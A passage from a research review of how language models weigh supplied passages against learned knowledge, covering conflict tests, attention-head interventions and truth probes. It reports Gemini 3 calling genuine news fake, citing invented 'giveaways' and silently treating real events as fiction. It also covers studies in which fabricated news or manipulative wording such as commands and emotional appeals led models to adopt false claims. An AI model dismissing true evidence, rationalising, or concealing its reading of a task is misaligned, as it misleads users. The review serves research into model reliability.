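Reader C favoured Paris far more strongly than reader D, yet C switched and D did not. An answer shows only whether the source factor was larger than the prior odds. To infer anything about either the prior or trust, an experimenter needs separate evidence about the other.

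Reading a claim can also change how much the reader trusts its source. Reader B expected the source to be right nine times in ten but, after seeing what it said, gives it less than a 1% chance of being right this time. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people also revise their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim is. An experimenter therefore cannot measure a model's trust in a source using ordinary claims and assume that the model will trust the source equally on a claim about London.

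### Scoring facts and passages separately

One could try to calculate the source factor from a model's probabilities. If the model gives Paris 0.95 and London 0.001 without the passage, and Paris 0.47 and London 0.51 with it, the passage has multiplied the odds of London by about 1,000. But copying and obedience also raise the probability of "London", so this figure measures the passage's whole effect, and trust may be only part of that.

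Comparing many facts and many passages is more informative. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed one score for each. The persuasion score measures how much a passage c changes the probabilities of the answers to a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | q, c) log[P(a | q, c) / P̄(a | q)].

P̄(a | q) is the probability of answer a averaged over all the passages in the test, each weighted by how likely it is. A score of 0 means that the passage leaves this average unchanged. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of the passages,

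χ(q) = Σ_c P(c) ψ(c, q),

so it measures how easily passages in general can change the answer to that question.

Suppose a test uses two equally likely passages about France, one naming London and the other Lyon. After each passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to the city named. Averaged over the two passages, the probabilities are 0.9 for Paris and 0.05 each for London and Lyon. Paris adds nothing to the persuasion score because its probability equals its average, so each passage scores 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.05), or about 0.07. The question's susceptibility is also about 0.07.

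Suppose the passages concern an invented country, and the model gives 0.9 to whichever city the passage names and 0.1 to a third city. Each passage scores 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.45), or about 0.62, and so does the question. The maximum with two such passages is log 2, or 0.69, reached when the passage completely determines the answer.

If both sets of passages have the same wording and cite the same sources, those features cannot by themselves explain why the model is less susceptible to the passages about France. Its knowledge of France probably explains the difference. That knowledge may work directly, by making London an unlikely answer, or indirectly, by making a source that gives that answer look unreliable. The susceptibility score includes both effects. Persuasion scores can instead be used to compare different passages about the same fact.

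The scores ignore the direction of a change. A passage that says "London" but shifts the model's answer to "Lyon" can score as highly as one that shifts it to the answer the passage gives. When Du and colleagues tested the persuasion score on one model, passages whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than the others for 59% of topics with open questions and 34% with yes-or-no questions. The scores also depend on which passages the experimenter includes, because the baseline is an average over them.

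The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which are now mainly of historical interest. They used 122 types of fact, such as a country's capital, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. On open questions, passages that mentioned the question's subject were more persuasive than those that did not for 95% to 100% of the fact types. In the model they studied most closely, familiar subjects had lower susceptibility scores, as one would expect if the model had stronger priors about them.

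### Confidence and distance from the truth

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) examined how often models followed a supplied document and how this varied with two quantities. The first was the model's initial confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in the answer it gave without a document. The second was how far the document's answer differed from the correct one. The 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers multiplied many of the numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, substantially or comically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

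Models adopted the document's answer less often when they had been more confident in their own. Each 10-percentage-point increase in initial confidence was associated with their following the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. They also followed it less often when its answer was further from the truth.

The first pattern is fairly direct evidence that prior confidence affects the answer. The second is ambiguous. A dose ten times too high is unlikely to be right, so t is small, but a misplaced decimal point would also produce it, so m is large. Either could lead a sensible reader to keep the learned answer. The absurd substitutes in other conflict tests have the same ambiguity. An experimenter could compare a dose ten times too high with one nine times too high, which is about as implausible but doesn't look like a common slip.

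*ClashEval* also included correct documents that contradicted wrong learned answers, which helps to rule out a general distrust of documents. When only the learned answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer 90% of the time. Opus therefore wasn't resisting documents in general. It was better at telling which ones to resist, although each model was right about a different set of questions. (The abstract says that models abandon correct answers over 60% of the time, but this holds for only two of the six models.)

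All these models are now old, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, partly because it shows that a model's answers may not reflect all the information in its probabilities. For three models, Wu and colleagues compared the answer given with the document to the answer given without it, and kept the one with the higher average word probability. This improved the accuracy of all three.

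### Wording, evidence and tone

A user can state the same false claim in ways that deserve more or less trust. The 2026 study by Du and colleagues that introduced the London example tested this by wording each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. The researchers asked the model two questions about each claim, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the model as following the claim only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. They used only claims for which the model had answered both questions correctly when the claim was absent. Sixteen models, from three families and with up to 30 billion parameters, had enough usable claims.

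Some results look like a reasonable response to evidence. Models were influenced more by claims that cite an authority and less by hedged ones. They also followed a claim less often than average when it took the form "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France". Like a report of someone else's opinion, that sentence doesn't assert that London is the capital of France.

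Other results are harder to attribute to trust because the wordings give no evidence for the claim. The most effective wordings included talk suited to small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Emotional appeals, including one that told the model to "just accept the goddamn truth", also worked better than average. The commands may work because models learn to obey instructions.

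Models did not follow sarcastic wording significantly less often than average. Someone who says "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" means that London is not the capital. A model that judged whether the speaker was vouching for the claim should have given it very little weight.

The study ranks the wordings by their average effect across models, so it doesn't show how much a particular phrase would change a given model's answers. The ranking may also depend on the exact sentences used. The July 2026 conference version highlights formal wording, commands, emotional appeals and authority, and does not name child-directed speech among the strongest wordings.

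Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, while the tuned Qwen models followed them about as often at every size. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger priors. But larger models could equally be following fewer claims because they give less weight to what users say. In some families, wording also had more effect in larger models, possibly because they are more sensitive to the source. But the smallest tuned Gemma model followed nearly every claim, so its rate had little room to vary with wording.

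Instruction tuning also generally made models follow the claims less, although the tuned version of one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed them 18.1% more than its base version. The paper attributes the decrease to tuning that teaches models to attend more closely to instructions and examples in the prompt, but closer attention would seem to make models follow the claims more. A habit of correcting users would better explain the decrease.

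### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also reject true reports because it is wrong about something else. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it replied that they were fabricated.

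Karpathy, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, says that Gemini called real Wikipedia entries AI-generated and pointed to tiny details in image thumbnails as giveaways. He then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once it was on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date.

If Gemini was confident that the year was 2024, its doubts about news from 2025 were reasonable. Suppose it assigned a probability of 0.001 to the year being 2025, and thought that if it was 2024, there was a 1 in 20 chance that a user would present fake news from the future. One article would raise the probability of 2025 only to about 0.02. Further articles from the same user would add little, because someone playing a trick would supply more than one. Search results reach the model by a route the user does not control. If the chance of fakes there was 1 in 100,000, the same news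 would raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.99.

The episode is therefore better evidence of how much Gemini trusts a source than of what it believes about particular events. Most of those events happened after its training data ended, so it probably had no learned answers for the articles to contradict. It seems to have judged them fake because of their dates. The "giveaways" came from genuine material, so Gemini was presumably finding reasons for a conclusion it had already reached.

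Gemini's replies suggest a firm assumption that the year was 2024, but it is unclear where that assumption came from. Karpathy suspected that the test version had an outdated system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede a conversation. If that prompt gave the year as 2024, the articles contradicted other supplied text rather than something Gemini had learned. Turning on the search tool may also have changed the instructions, so comparing the replies before and after was not a controlled test.

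Later reports suggest that an outdated prompt may not fully explain the behavior. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking the released model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future in its reasoning. It returned the edits without mentioning this.

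*Gemini's hypothetical present*, a post from early 2026, gives similar examples in which the search tool was on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, although in its reasoning it had described the search results as looking like satire or an alternate reality. For a question about the vice president, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" but planned to answer from them as "current reality". A conflict test that scored only the final answers would count these cases as following the source. The reasoning suggests acceptance without belief, since Gemini used the reports as premises while doubting that the events had happened. This evidence is indirect because users see only a summary of the reasoning, which may not reflect everything that produced the answer. Still, these cases show that Gemini did not always trust news it received through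 search.

### Forecasts from news that models call fabricated

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied the opposite case, in which models relied on false reports. They asked models to forecast share prices and the outcomes of real prediction-market questions, using five news passages. In the main test, one passage was a fabricated report of an event that favoured one outcome. When a model had originally forecast the opposite outcome, adding the report reversed its forecast in 82% of cases for shares and 74% for prediction markets. When the share forecasts were repeated without the report, 17% reversed by chance.

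In separate conversations, the researchers showed four models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. Depending on the model, they said yes to 92% to 100% of the fabricated passages and 20% to 68% of the genuine ones. Across all four, the averages were 98% and 46%. It is tempting to conclude that the models knew the reports were false and used them anyway, but the high rate for genuine news makes this doubtful. If one passage in five is fabricated, the probability that a flagged passage is fabricated is

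(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.46),

or about 35%. Most flagged passages would be genuine.

Zhang and Stadie's conclusion that the models cannot tell fabricated news from real news is too strong, because the models flagged fabricated passages about twice as often as genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fake, the models picked it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They evidently had information that distinguished the passages, but used a poor threshold when judging each one alone. Genuine news from after their training may look invented simply because it is unfamiliar, as it did to Gemini 3.

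An automatic judge read the models' written explanations and found that systems that searched for news once gave the fabricated event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts. Only 6% of the explanations questioned whether the event was real. The models were clearly using the event as a premise, but it is less certain that they believed it had happened. The task asked for a forecast, not a check on the news, and the question about fabrication came in a separate conversation, so the models never had to doubt the report while relying on it.

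A model can also reverse its forecast in response to a report that it rates as probably false. Suppose it forecasts a 0.2% fall in a share price, then receives a report of an event that would raise the price by 1%. If it assigns a 35% probability to the event being real, its forecast should become 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × (−0.2), or a rise of 0.22%.

The prompt in the fabrication test gave the date, so the date was not in dispute. When the researchers tested the models on 20 events from 2026, every model answered "unknown" for all of them. The models therefore had no learned answer about whether the reported event had happened, so this was not strictly a conflict test. The study shows how models use unfamiliar news, but it does not show that a report can overturn something they have learned.

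Doubt raised in one part of a system can also be missing from its final forecast. One of the systems tested averaged forecasts from ten copies of a model, and a supervisor could replace that average with its own forecast. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated report, the supervisor noted that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the system used the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

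The size of a forecast could reveal more than its direction. An experimenter could record a model's forecast without the report (f₀), with the report (f), and when told that the event is certainly real (f₁). If the model weighs the two possibilities in proportion to their probabilities, the probability it is giving to the event is

p = (f − f₀) / (f₁ − f₀).

With forecasts of −0.2%, 0.88% and 1%, p is 0.9. The experimenter could then ask, in the same conversation, how likely the report is to be true. If the answer were 35%, the forecast would give the event much more weight than that probability justifies.

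## Tracing which parts of the network produce the answer

Changing the prompt can rule out some explanations of an answer, but copying, obedience and trust can all still produce "London". Researchers who have a model's weights can also trace the computation from prompt to answer and alter parts of it to see whether the answer changes.

### Layers, attention heads and activations

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, then updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. The numbers it computes for a particular prompt are called its activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers for each token.

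Each layer adds two contributions to a token's list:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ.

Here xₗ is the list after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ is the contribution of a block that processes each token's list separately. Each attention block contains several parallel attention heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads across all its layers. At the end of a question about France's capital, one head may bring in information from "London" in the passage and another from "France". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

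Because the final list is a sum, researchers can convert a single head's contribution into scores and see how much it adds to each candidate answer. If a head adds 3 to the score of "London" and 2 to that of "Paris", it multiplies the odds of London over Paris by e¹, or about 2.7. This method misses the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers. It is also less reliable in early layers, where the numbers may not yet convert sensibly into words.

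Researchers can also intervene by multiplying a head's output by some number while the model runs. Multiplying by 0 switches the head off, and multiplying by 5 strengthens it. If the answer changes, the head can influence it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work by Serrano and Smith showing that observing which words a head draws on does not reliably reveal what mattered to the output.

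Switching a head off can also give misleading results. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for one that researchers have disabled. A head may therefore have been helping to produce an answer even if the answer stays the same when the head is switched off.

### Heads that favour memory or the passage

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick measured the contribution of each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, using 200 prompts that named the wrong capital for a country. They identified one "memory head", which raised the score of the learned capital, and one "in-context head", which raised the score of the city in the prompt.

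They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7 and ran all of their nearly 63,000 prompts. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of learned answers fell from 43% to 4%. A single head can therefore largely control the answer. But the negative multiplier reversed the head's contribution, making the learned capital less likely, so the result probably exaggerates how much the head normally matters.

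The opposite change was harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of learned answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because other researchers have traced much of a model's stored knowledge to the blocks that process each token separately.

The memory head raises the scores of geographical words in general, so it does not detect truth. When the researchers made the same adjustments on a broader set of facts, the model gave fewer learned answers, fewer passage answers and more invalid replies. The component seems to help the model recall places, so the name "memory head" is too general.

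### Suppressing the word in the passage

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They described a competition between a factual mechanism, which recalls "Apple", and a counterfactual one, which copies "Google". GPT-2 small gave the copied word a higher probability than the recalled one in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

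Two attention heads near the end of the network provided about 70% of the heads' total support for the learned answer. Switching off both heads reduced the share of learned answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the copied word by five instead raised the share to about 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, strengthening three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

These heads drew on the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". McDougall and colleagues had already found that one of the two heads mainly did this on ordinary text, and they called the process copy suppression. For example, earlier layers may predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love", a word already in the text. The head detects this prediction, finds the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. Copy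 suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect across a large sample of web text, most of which had nothing to do with false claims.

This left open whether the heads suppress a false statement because it is false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by making the first statement true. They gave the model a prompt stating that Apple developed the iPhone, followed by the same sentence for it to complete. If the heads responded to falsehood, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy, but correct answers became steadily less common. GPT-2 small gave the right word less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% at ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The supposed fact heads suppress copying in general, including copying of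 true statements.

A model may therefore keep its learned answer partly because it has suppressed the passage's word. Suppose copying gives "London" a raw score of 10 and recall gives "Paris" 9. "London" is then about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris". If copy suppression lowers the score of "London" by 2, "Paris" becomes about 2.7 times as probable as "London", although its own score is still 9. If the passage had named Paris, the same heads would have lowered the score of "Paris". Someone who saw only the final answer might wrongly conclude that the model had judged the passage false.

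Suppression explains why the model didn't answer London, but not why it answered Paris rather than Lyon. For that, the model must have learned something about France or found the answer elsewhere in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contained the right answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, as when the question is which company made "Microsoft Office 2007". With the two heads at ten times their usual strength, GPT-2 small gave the right answer to 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the learned answer nor the false one. Much of what looked like improved recall was probably copying from the subject's name. The gap between the two groups of prompts was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to have recalled more of the facts.

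### When the prompt or the model changes

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) also replicated the study, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, and found that nearly half of the original prompts did not contradict a correct learned answer. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues removed the faulty prompts and still found the main pattern in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

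Rewording the prompt changed GPT-2 small's answers about as much as strengthening the two heads did. The original prompts make the model finish a sentence it has just read in full, which encourages copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the model gave the learned answer 50% of the time, up from 5%. Strengthening the two heads with the original wording had raised the rate to 46%. The two prompt versions used somewhat different sets of facts, but the similar results suggest that the 96% figure mostly measured how readily GPT-2 completes a repeated sentence.

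When the researchers combined the question format with stronger heads, the model gave the learned answer 2,751 times and the passage's answer 175 times. They report this as 94% learned answers, which leaves out about 1,400 replies that matched neither. Learned answers made up 64% of all replies.

The results were much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. One intervention switched off the head that most favoured the false word, and another strengthened the two heads that most favoured the learned word. Both had only a mild effect, with the share of learned answers rising from 15% to 22%. Newer models may spread this computation over more heads, or the scores may fail to identify the heads that matter. In either case, the two-head account of GPT-2 small is a poor guide to how a current model produces a learned answer that contradicts the passage.

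Even within one model, a head's role can depend on the passage. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a one-sentence false claim with a coherent paragraph supporting the same claim. They selected the four heads in Gemma-2b that, when switched off, most increased the probability of the passage answer after the single sentence, by 11 to 18 percentage points. After the paragraph, switching off two of the four instead lowered the probability of the passage answer, by 13 and 17 points, and raised that of the learned answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reasonably treats "memory" and "context" as the dominant functions of such heads, not their only ones.

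Interventions can also work against one another. In Gemma-2b, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03 after the persuasive paragraph. Intervening on the most useful component raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten only to 0.14. Changing early parts alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. An experimenter who labels a head using one kind of passage should therefore retest it on any other kind before using the label to explain an answer.

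### What the 2026 recall study adds

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiments on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Yu and colleagues had found that models gave the learned capital over the one in the context more often for countries that appear often in training text. This pattern held at least partly in 17 of the 31 models but was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B, which may have been trained on enough text to learn even the rarer capitals well.

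Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the activations after each layer into probabilities and compared those of the two cities. In every model family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. The researchers did not disable any part of the network, so this shows where the preference becomes readable, which may be later than where it forms. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found a signal of conflict between passage and memory in models' middle layers. This signal may therefore appear before the preferred answer is readable, although the model may not use it to choose an answer.

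Some of the results look like simple copying. When the false sentence appeared twice, every Pythia model tested gave the answer from the passage 85% to 97% of the time. Changing "The capital of Poland is London" to "is not London" made almost no difference to the smallest Pythia model, which evidently responded to the name rather than the claim. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the same change reduced the rate of such answers by 42 percentage points.

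Other results are harder to explain by copying. Pythia-2.8B gave the passage answer 29% of the time when the question immediately followed the false sentence, but 93% of the time when about 100 words on plant cells separated them. If the model tended to copy recent words, the rate should have fallen with the added text. The effect was inconsistent in other model families and often reversed, so an explanation that works for Pythia may not apply to newer models.

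### A direction that switches between sources

Individual heads change roles, but a more general mechanism may determine which source a model uses. To look for one, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained Llama-3.1 8B to reliably follow instructions either to ignore a passage or to use only that passage. They then ran the model on two prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions, and copied the output of the attention blocks in some layers from one run into the other.

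Copying the output of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or back. Yet in runs switched from memory to the passage, the passage answer had a low probability until after layer 24. The model seems to select a source several layers before it retrieves the answer.

The researchers then found a single direction in the activations after layer 16 that carried this choice. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in the list, and a model's activations can lie further along it or less far. If h is the list for the last token of the prompt and u is the direction, with length 1, the intervention replaces h with

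h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The middle term removes h's component along this direction, and the last term replaces it with a chosen amount, c. The rest of h stays the same. The model tends to answer from the passage when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6.

To test the direction, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set c themselves. They counted a success only if the model gave the passage answer with one setting and the learned answer with the other. The model succeeded on 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked 73% of the time on the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not received the special training, so the training apparently made use of a direction that already existed. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

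This result supports the earlier evidence, from changing the instruction, that a model can follow a passage without altering the stored fact. The intervention changed only the last token's activations, after the model had processed the passage, and the learned answer was still available. The result also fits the distinction between belief and acceptance. The direction comes from a contrast between two instructions, so its value may reflect only which source the task calls for. For example, a model could set it towards the passage while summarising a novel in which London is the capital of France.

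However, a model that was convinced by a passage because it represented the source as reliable might also push the direction towards the passage, just as an instruction does. The experiment does not separate these causes, because the instruction always determined which source was appropriate.

A single direction may also be too simple to describe how models use context and memory. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) examined explanations that models wrote for their answers, which can draw on a passage and on memory at once. Describing these mixtures required two directions. Minder and colleagues' task allowed only one source at a time, and their direction worked better when the model could copy the answer straight from the passage than when the passage changed one step of a calculation and the model had to work out the rest.

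More recent work supports the separation between using a passage and storing a fact. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) scrambled the part of Qwen3-8B's activations that has the least direct effect on word scores. The model then followed passages considerably less often, especially when the scrambling was in layers 16 to 19, but recalled facts about as well as before. Scrambling a different part of the activations in the same layers damaged both abilities. The finding also shows a weakness in reading off word scores, which would largely miss the first part because it hardly affects those scores directly.

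### Restoring an answer the model did not give

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to recover learned answers after small models had followed a false passage. One false sentence placed Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. They compared the average activations for relevant false sentences like this one with those for irrelevant sentences containing the same wrong answer. They then added a large multiple of the difference to the activations where the wrong answer appeared in the passage.

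Before this, the models almost never gave the learned answer. Afterwards, Gemma2-2B gave it for up to 66% of the PopQA questions and T5Gemma-2B for up to 74%. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model reached only 25%. The researchers had selected questions that each model could answer correctly without the false claim, so the percentages measure how much of that knowledge they could recover.

Restoring the learned answer was harder than making a model copy the wrong one. The researchers could induce copying with a push a tenth as large, applied at the wrong answer, the subject of the question or the last token. They could restore the learned answer only by pushing at the wrong answer, and this often made the text less fluent. Pushing at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the learned answer.

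Farahani and colleagues explain that the successful intervention stopped the model from attending to the wrong answer in the passage. This is similar to deleting the word, which removes the contradiction, so we would expect the model to return to its learned answer. Minder and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their models had already processed the passage normally. Li and colleagues also report almost completely reversing models' preference for the passage, even after a persuasive paragraph. They recorded the output of a few carefully chosen attention heads and added a scaled copy of it when they ran the model again.

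If an intervention restores "Paris" while the passage is still in the prompt, the fact was still retrievable when the model answered "London". A failed intervention is much weaker evidence that the fact was irretrievable, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network, or another part may have compensated. Restoring "Paris" also doesn't show that the model believed it all along. People can recall an answer they have since rejected, such as the old capital of a country that has moved its government.

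### The same route with or without endorsement

Suppose tracing shows that a model answered "London" because certain attention heads copied the word from the passage, and that switching those heads off changes the answer to "Paris". The copying is then a cause of that particular reply, which would undermine any claim that the reply came from a separate belief about France. But copying the word is compatible with believing the passage. Someone who reads in a reliable atlas that a country has a new capital may believe it and still repeat the name straight from the page.

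An experimenter could compare two conversations that contain the same sentence about London. In one, the user says it comes from a novel and asks for the answer according to the novel. In the other, the user presents it as an official announcement and asks for the truth. If the same heads carry "London" to the answer in both, the experimenter can't tell from the route whether the model is reporting the claim or endorsing it. The experimenter could also measure Minder and colleagues' direction in each conversation. If its value is the same in both, it probably encodes which source to use. A difference would be harder to interpret because the two questions also set different tasks, and the experimenter would still need to find a signal that marks the claim itself as true.

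The routes in today's strongest models may differ from the ones described here. The detailed accounts of individual heads come mainly from GPT-2 and Pythia, and the experiments on switching directions used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Interventions like these require access to a model's weights and activations, which developers of the leading closed models generally do not give outside researchers.

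## Reading signals of truth inside the network while the passage is present

A truth probe is meant to measure whether the network treats a claim as true, which tracing how "London" reaches the answer cannot show. The probe compares the activations for "London is the capital of France" with those for sentences known to be true or false. Because the model doesn't have to answer a question, researchers hoped that probes would show what the model believes, regardless of what it says.

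### How a truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama 2 models with thousands of short statements, for example that a city is in a certain country or that one number is larger than another. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement, where the model has processed all of it. Their simplest probe takes the average activations for the true statements, μ₊, and for the false ones, μ₋. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a new sentence scores higher the further its activations h lie along it:

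θ = μ₊ − μ₋

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·h))

Suppose a layer used only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). If a new sentence's activations, measured from the overall average, are (0.5, 4), its score θ·h is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1, and p is about 0.73. In a conflict test, an experimenter could train the probe on ordinary facts, put the passage about France before the London sentence, and see how much p changes.

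The number p is the probe's output, though it looks like the model's degree of confidence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and may be very accurate, but they aren't what he believes.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the information their probes read. They asked Llama 2 to label statements as true or false, including the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced some of its activations with those from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so it was using something stored there.

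A second kind of probe needs no labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and co-authors proposed training a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term favours outputs that add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Levinstein and Herrmann report that these probes often classified over 80% of statements correctly and were slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers. This suggested that a network might represent a statement as true even when it output that the statement was false.

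### What else the signal could be

When Levinstein and Herrmann trained a probe without labels on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, its output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. These outputs satisfy the training formula almost perfectly, but the probe classified only 55% of the statements correctly.

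Probes trained with labels had a similar problem. Their accuracy dropped on negated sentences, a result Herrmann and Levinstein discuss in their later work. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated scientific facts only to between 53% and 60%.

Their broader objection is that many properties coincide with truth in any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence. A probe might instead detect whether a statement is commonly believed, appears in textbooks, or is believed by a particular person. Requiring the probe's outputs to be coherent doesn't help much, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the same test as one that detected truth.

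A conflict test can distinguish some of these alternatives. After the passage, "London is the capital of France" is still false, rarely believed and absent from textbooks, but the writer of the passage presumably believes it. The passage should therefore change the output of a probe for what some person in the text believes, but not the output of a probe for common belief.

There is fairly good evidence that probes detect more than plausible wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish. A probe that detected probable text would get most of these sentences wrong. Marks and Tegmark also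 built a set of likely and unlikely text that stated no facts, and concluded that their probes were not merely distinguishing likely text from unlikely text.

Testing with negated statements does not show whether the signal tracks truth or common belief, because a statement like "Paris is not in Germany" is both true and widely believed. Popular misconceptions would distinguish the two if the experimenter could be sure the model had learned that those misconceptions are false.

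Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the failures on negated sentences come from weaker models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more uniformly.

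To check that the probes had not created the pattern themselves, Bao and colleagues also trained them on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The probes ranked a true statement above a false one between 50% and 58% of the time for the random model and 100% of the time for the trained one. The network had therefore learned something in training that distinguishes these true statements from the false ones, though the control doesn't show whether that is truth or another property that correlates with it.

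*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could explain both the successes and the failures. It finds that models have a general truth direction as well as directions that work only for particular kinds of statement. Post-training also increased the separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on geography may therefore be unreliable when the passage in a conflict test is a claim the user insists on.

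### How a preceding statement moves the probe

Most early probe experiments used isolated sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on sentences that follow other statements. Many of its examples came from school science questions. One question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. The hypothesis is that one of the two answers is correct. The premises support the hypothesis if that answer is "December" and contradict it if it is "June".

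The researchers read the probe's output for the hypothesis alone, after the premises, and after a version of the premises that called each one incorrect. These are the average outputs for one probe, trained without any premises, on Llama 2 7B.

| Text before the hypothesis | Supported hypotheses | Contradicted hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |
| Premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
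| Premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

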